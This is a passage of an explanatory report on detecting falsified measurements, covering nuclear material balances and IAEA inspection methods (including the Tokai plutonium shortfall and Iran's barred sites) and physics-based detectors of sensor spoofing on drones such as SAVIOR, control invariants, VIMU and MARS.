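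Another discrepancy came to light at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government said the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened, and denied that anyone had removed any illicitly, as The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported. By April the responsible ministry had explained most of the gap, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003):

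| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Mixed with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 |
| Decayed during storage | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unaccounted for | 59 |

The first two items, about two thirds of the total, are ordinary terms of the balance that the earlier tally evidently left out or underestimated. The IAEA endorsed the findings, but the remaining 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities. The balance cannot show whether this remainder is the sum of small measurement errors over the life of the plant or something more serious.

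### What inspectors measure for themselves

The operator has supplied all the figures in the balance so far. If the plant in the first example loses 8 kg and the operator records the lower stock of 239 kg, the loss appears in MUF, but if the operator still reports 247 kg, MUF stays at 3 kg however much is missing. This is coordinated falsification by a party that controls every reading. The IAEA says inspectors can detect it only by taking their own measurements of the containers and comparing them with the declared values.

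Suppose inspectors could measure the whole closing stock as accurately as the operator, with a standard deviation of 2.5 kg. The difference between the two results would have a standard deviation of 3.5 kg, so a gap of 8 kg would be 2.3 standard deviations and exceed a limit of two. This comparison is more sensitive than the full balance because it uses two measurements of one stock instead of measurements of four quantities. Inspectors can also recalculate MUF from their own figures, which here would give 11 kg. The independent meters that Xia added to the safety gate for grid agents serve the same purpose.

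In practice inspectors measure a random sample and project the differences onto the whole stock. The IAEA's approximate formula for the number of containers to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the loss, and D is the smallest number of containers that would have to be emptied to make up the amount of concern. If 100 containers should hold 2 kg each and the amount of concern is 8 kg, D is 4, and inspectors need to check 53 containers to keep the chance of missing the loss to 5%. If the loss is spread over more containers, inspectors are more likely to pick an affected one, but they need a more precise measurement to notice the shortfall. They therefore divide the sample between quick methods that find empty containers and slower ones that find small differences.

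Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal that shows no tampering is evidence that the contents have not changed since the last measurement. For example, when a reactor runs for more than a year between refuellings, inspectors can rely on the seal instead of measuring the fuel in the core. They also wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material, which can reveal what people have handled there.

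An operator who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it, so the IAEA also makes random inspections at short notice. The chance that these inspections catch a violation depends on how often they happen and how long the evidence lasts.

These checks don't help if material passes through a plant that inspectors don't know about. Such a plant is like an unrecorded pipe at a junction, except that someone may have left it out on purpose. After undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states, the IAEA began a programme in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led in 1997 to a model for additional agreements that give the IAEA more information and wider access. The IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has such an agreement in force.

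### The IAEA's position in late 2026

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. The IAEA no longer draws a safeguards conclusion for some states with small nuclear programmes, because their outdated agreements limit what it can verify.

All nuclear material in Japan is subject to IAEA safeguards, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Japan has repeatedly postponed completing its new reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Once the plant operates at commercial scale, its accounts will have the same problem of size.

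Inspectors cannot close the balance in Iran, which has not let them return to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The IAEA can carry the last verified stock forward in its books, but it has no closing measurement to compare with that figure, so there is no MUF to test. The agency lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the ways a state could conceal a removal of material, although a refusal does not prove that one took place.

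The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in September 2026 that the lack of information was a "serious proliferation concern", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi*. In November the agency wrote in a confidential report that it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

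## Drones and vehicles: laws of motion where no balance closes

Nuclear inspectors can measure what crosses a plant's boundary, but nobody can do that for a drone. Its rotors push air downward, the wind pushes it sideways, and no meter records the momentum and energy that constantly pass between the drone and the air. The totals for drone and air together stay constant, but most terms of the balance are unmeasured. Defenders therefore use Newton's laws to predict how the drone should move, and treat the difference between the prediction and the sensor readings as the residual.

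### Sensors that check one another

A typical drone carries a satellite receiver that gives its position, accelerometers, gyroscopes that measure how fast it rotates, and a magnetometer that serves as a compass. Acceleration adds up over time to speed, and speed adds up to a change in position. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, a study of detectors for autonomous vehicles, write this for steps of a tenth of a second:

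p₁ = p₀ + 0.1v₀

v₁ = v₀ + 0.1a₀

Here p is position, v is speed and a is acceleration. If an accelerometer measures a, the two relations hold regardless of the vehicle's weight or the wind. Like a balance equation, they need no recorded parameters.

Suppose a drone is hovering when its reported position starts to drift east, faster and faster, reaching 10 m after ten seconds. To move that way, the drone would have needed a steady acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and a lean of about 1.2 degrees, because a drone of this kind moves sideways by tilting. If the accelerometers and gyroscopes show neither, their readings imply that the drone has not moved. The residual, which is the difference between the reported position and the one implied by these sensors, is then 10 m, or five times the receiver's standard deviation if that is 2 m.

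If an autopilot is holding the drone's position when it receives the same false signal, it responds to the apparent drift by flying west, so the reported position hardly changes while the other sensors record real movement. In one of Quinonez and colleagues' tests, the autopilot's data showed the drone at its destination when it had landed somewhere else.

A drone's accelerometers can check its position only for a short time. They also register gravity, so the software needs the drone's tilt to work out its sideways acceleration. A tilt error of a tenth of a degree adds a false acceleration of 0.017 m/s², which puts the predicted position off by 0.9 m after ten seconds and by 31 m after a minute.

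Navigation software therefore keeps using satellite positions to correct the inertial estimate (based on accelerometers and gyroscopes), which makes the two less independent. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes how, on larger aircraft, false satellite positions also corrupt the inertial system meant to be the fallback.

Accelerometers also respond only to changes in speed, so they cannot distinguish a hovering drone from one moving steadily. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out that residual detectors respond well to a sudden jump in a reading but raise no alarm for a long time when the error grows slowly.

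### Predicting motion from the motor commands

If the accelerometers or gyroscopes are themselves false, a defender needs other evidence. The commands to the motors can provide it. Each rotor's thrust is roughly proportional to the square of its speed, so for a level drone

vertical acceleration = b(Ω₁² + Ω₂² + Ω₃² + Ω₄²)/m − g.

Ω₁ to Ω₄ are the rotor speeds, m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b is a thrust factor that depends on the propellers. Differences in speed between the rotors make the drone tilt or turn.

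Newton's second law is as reliable as the conservation of mass, but applying it requires a complete list of forces. The thrust formula is a component equation and does not include wind. Suppose a drone with a recorded mass of 1.5 kg carries an extra 0.3 kg. Its motors must produce more thrust to hover, and the model, using the recorded mass, predicts that the extra thrust will lift the drone about 1 m in the first second. The drone stays where it is, so a correct altitude reading looks false.

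A light wind has a similar effect. A push of 0.3 newtons, about the weight of 30 grams, accelerates the 1.5 kg drone at 0.2 m/s², as much as the false drift in the earlier example. The accelerometers would register this push, but a prediction based only on motor commands would omit it.

### Control invariants

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, avoided modelling each force separately. Their detector predicts how the vehicle and its control software together respond to a target, such as a roll angle (sideways tilt) of 10 degrees. It uses two linear equations:

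x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here u is the target, x is the current state, x′ is the next state and y is the predicted reading. A standard software tool finds the coefficients A to D that best fit data from normal trips. The researchers call the fitted equations control invariants, because the vehicle should follow them as long as its weight, shape and control settings stay the same.

The detector averages the squared error between predicted and measured values over a window of a few seconds, then starts again from zero. The researchers set the threshold at the largest average they saw in normal operation. For one small quadcopter, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91. Under the published algorithm, a steady roll-angle error of about 9.5 degrees would only just reach that threshold.

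Tests of the detector covered eleven set-ups, with quadcopters, a six-rotor drone and ground rovers. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest simulated. Each set-up completed 20 new normal missions without a false alarm. In 20 more missions with false sensor readings, false motor signals or altered control settings, the detector caught every attack, taking 0.2 seconds on average.

These are good results, but 20 missions without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to one in seven missions for a given vehicle. Many of the attacks were also large. In one trial, a false roll reading crashed a real quadcopter even though the detector had raised the alarm after a tenth of a second. Choi and colleagues left open how a vehicle should respond to an alarm. This is harder to decide for a drone than for a water plant, because a drone in the air cannot simply shut down.

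In a test with a sharp turn, the errors stayed small in winds of up to 25 metres per second (storm force) and grew markedly at 30. They probably stayed small partly because the equations describe a vehicle whose controller is already correcting for the wind. The high threshold also helps.

The equations for one vehicle did not work for another, or even for the same model of quadcopter running a different control program. Choi and colleagues recognised that a changed payload would also require a new model, and suggested preparing one for each configuration. They assumed that an attacker would not know the vehicle's properties, control settings and current commands all at once. As an extra safeguard, they proposed that the vehicle occasionally switch to secret control settings and make a few manoeuvres, similar to the hidden test signals used against replay attacks.

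### SAVIOR

Two years later, Quinonez and colleagues replaced the linear equations with the full nonlinear equations of motion. Twelve equations track a quadcopter's position, speed, angles and rotation. They contain seven parameters, including the mass and the thrust factor, which must be fitted once for each drone. The detector predicts the next reading from the motor commands and recent readings. It then adds up the residuals using the same kind of cumulative test that some of these researchers had used at the Singapore water plant, so the sum does not reset to zero at the end of a time window.

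SAVIOR ran on an Intel Aero drone, on a model car and in a flight simulator. On the drone, it used about 5% of the processor's time. It took 0.2 seconds to flag a false satellite position and 0.1 seconds to flag a false camera image that shifted the car's lane by half a metre.

The SAVIOR paper compares its detector with its own version of Choi's. On the drone, SAVIOR caught nearly all the false gyroscope readings with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the older method did so only with a rate of about 40%. This difference probably exaggerates SAVIOR's advantage somewhat, because the copy used a fixed three-second window, whereas Choi and colleagues had chosen windows of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds to suit each vehicle.

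Quinonez and colleagues also measured how far false data could move the drone without setting off an alarm, the same measure of harm used at the water plant. The drone left its target position under both detectors but strayed farther under the older one. When the altitude reading was false for 20 seconds, the simulated drone crashed under the older detector without an alarm. Under SAVIOR, its altitude changed slowly, and it returned to the correct height once the false signal stopped.

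SAVIOR raised false alarms when a simulated gust made the drone oscillate, because its model did not include wind. Adding wind sensor readings to the equations reduced the problem in simulation. The real flights took place in almost no wind, so the researchers could not test the detector in windy conditions outdoors.

### Later work on wind, loads and real flights

*VIMU* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls SAVIOR's model too simple because it leaves out electrical and mechanical losses in the motors. Its own model adds terms for air resistance, the battery's voltage and internal resistance, and the time a rotor takes to change speed. This model needs 19 recorded numbers where SAVIOR's needs seven, so it can be more accurate, but there are more numbers to get wrong.

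They also argue that gyroscope noise had forced earlier detectors to use loose thresholds. Their detector filters out rapid fluctuations so that a small, lasting shift stands out, and it caught more of the hard-to-detect gyroscope falsifications than SAVIOR's detector and two others did. They report that it tolerates considerable wind, but it doesn't cover collisions or flight close to obstacles, and it assumes that the motors do what the software commands.

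That assumption can fail because attackers increasingly target a drone's control and drive systems directly, according to heise online's *SHIELD*, a news report on a 2025 study of attack recovery. A check that considers only the sensors is therefore incomplete.

*MARS* (Meng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds independent evidence from small sensors that count each rotor's revolutions. Its software combines rotor speeds with satellite position and compass heading to estimate the drone's tilt and rotation without using the accelerometers or gyroscopes. It then compares this estimate with the readings from those instruments. Spare accelerometers and gyroscopes would help much less, because interference that affects one usually affects others of the same kind.

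In simulation, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detector caught 99.8% of one type of false inertial reading, while a standard cumulative test caught 93.7% and a chi-square test 79.2%. It was also much faster, taking 0.02 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 for the cumulative test and 1.5 for the chi-square test. Speed matters because hovering drones using three other recovery methods crashed after one to three seconds on average, while those running MARS stayed in the air. Real drones reportedly also survived such attacks and completed their missions.

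Even so, a 1% rate would mean 36 seconds of false alarm per flight hour if it measures the share of time the alarm is wrongly on. The estimate is also less accurate when the drone moves fast or turns sharply, since the thrust formula is simplest near hovering, so MARS begins its response by bringing the drone to a hover. Sudden disturbances can also trigger individual alarms, so MARS responds only after several occur within a short period.

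Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary flights. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) concludes that existing defences fail in real small-drone flight, where vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic interference hide false signals or cause false alarms. It adds that cross-checks between sensors fail when all the false inputs agree, as they do in coordinated falsification. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) found that methods relying on a model's predictions did worse when the false data lasted longer or affected several sensors. It tested only a simulated cart that balances a pole, so it offers at most weak evidence about drones.

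*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) found that in simulated flights with false position readings, a drone could cross its safety limit even though an ordinary filter was checking every command. The filter relied on the same readings as the autopilot. Xia's ordinary gate on the solar feeder had the same weakness.

### Why the noise floor is higher than in a tank or a grid

A constant error in a water tank's flow meter causes an error in the calculated level that grows in proportion to time. On a drone, a constant error in acceleration makes the error in the calculated position grow with the square of time, so it becomes a hundred times larger when the elapsed time is ten times longer. The residual tests on a power grid avoid this problem because they do not add up errors over time.

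The operator of a tank can meter the main flows in and out, while a drone usually has no instrument to measure the wind. A slow process also gives a detector time to average out noise. A running sum that takes three minutes to expose a false water level would be too slow for a vehicle that can crash in two seconds.

### A learned model as evidence

A failed mass balance at a tank has few possible causes besides a false reading. But a drone may depart from its predicted path because of a gust, a heavier load, a worn propeller or a weak battery, none of which violates a physical law. In a survey of attack detection for vehicles, Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds because the system follows immutable physical laws. Coefficients fitted to data do not meet that definition, because they describe one vehicle under the conditions in which the data was collected.

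They are also harder to audit than GeCo's learned equation for the Singapore tank, which could be checked against conservation of mass. An engineer can weigh a drone to check its recorded mass, but no law gives the right value for its air resistance.

Neural networks can capture effects that simple equations miss. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (2025) reports that a learned detector beat cumulative and sequential tests on most measures, across quadcopter models and noise levels. But *PI-WAN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of motion prediction, points out that purely learned models generalise poorly outside their training data, while purely physical ones struggle with wind and changing payloads. Quinonez and colleagues add that a neural network may learn motions no real drone could make, and that its alarms give little indication of the cause.

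A common compromise is to keep Newton's equations and train a network to learn only what they leave out. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) does this for fast flight, with a learned term for accelerations that the basic model does not explain. The term improves control, but it would be risky in a detector that kept learning during flight. If a sensor began to report a false acceleration, the network could learn it as another unexplained force, and the residual would shrink even though the reading was still false.
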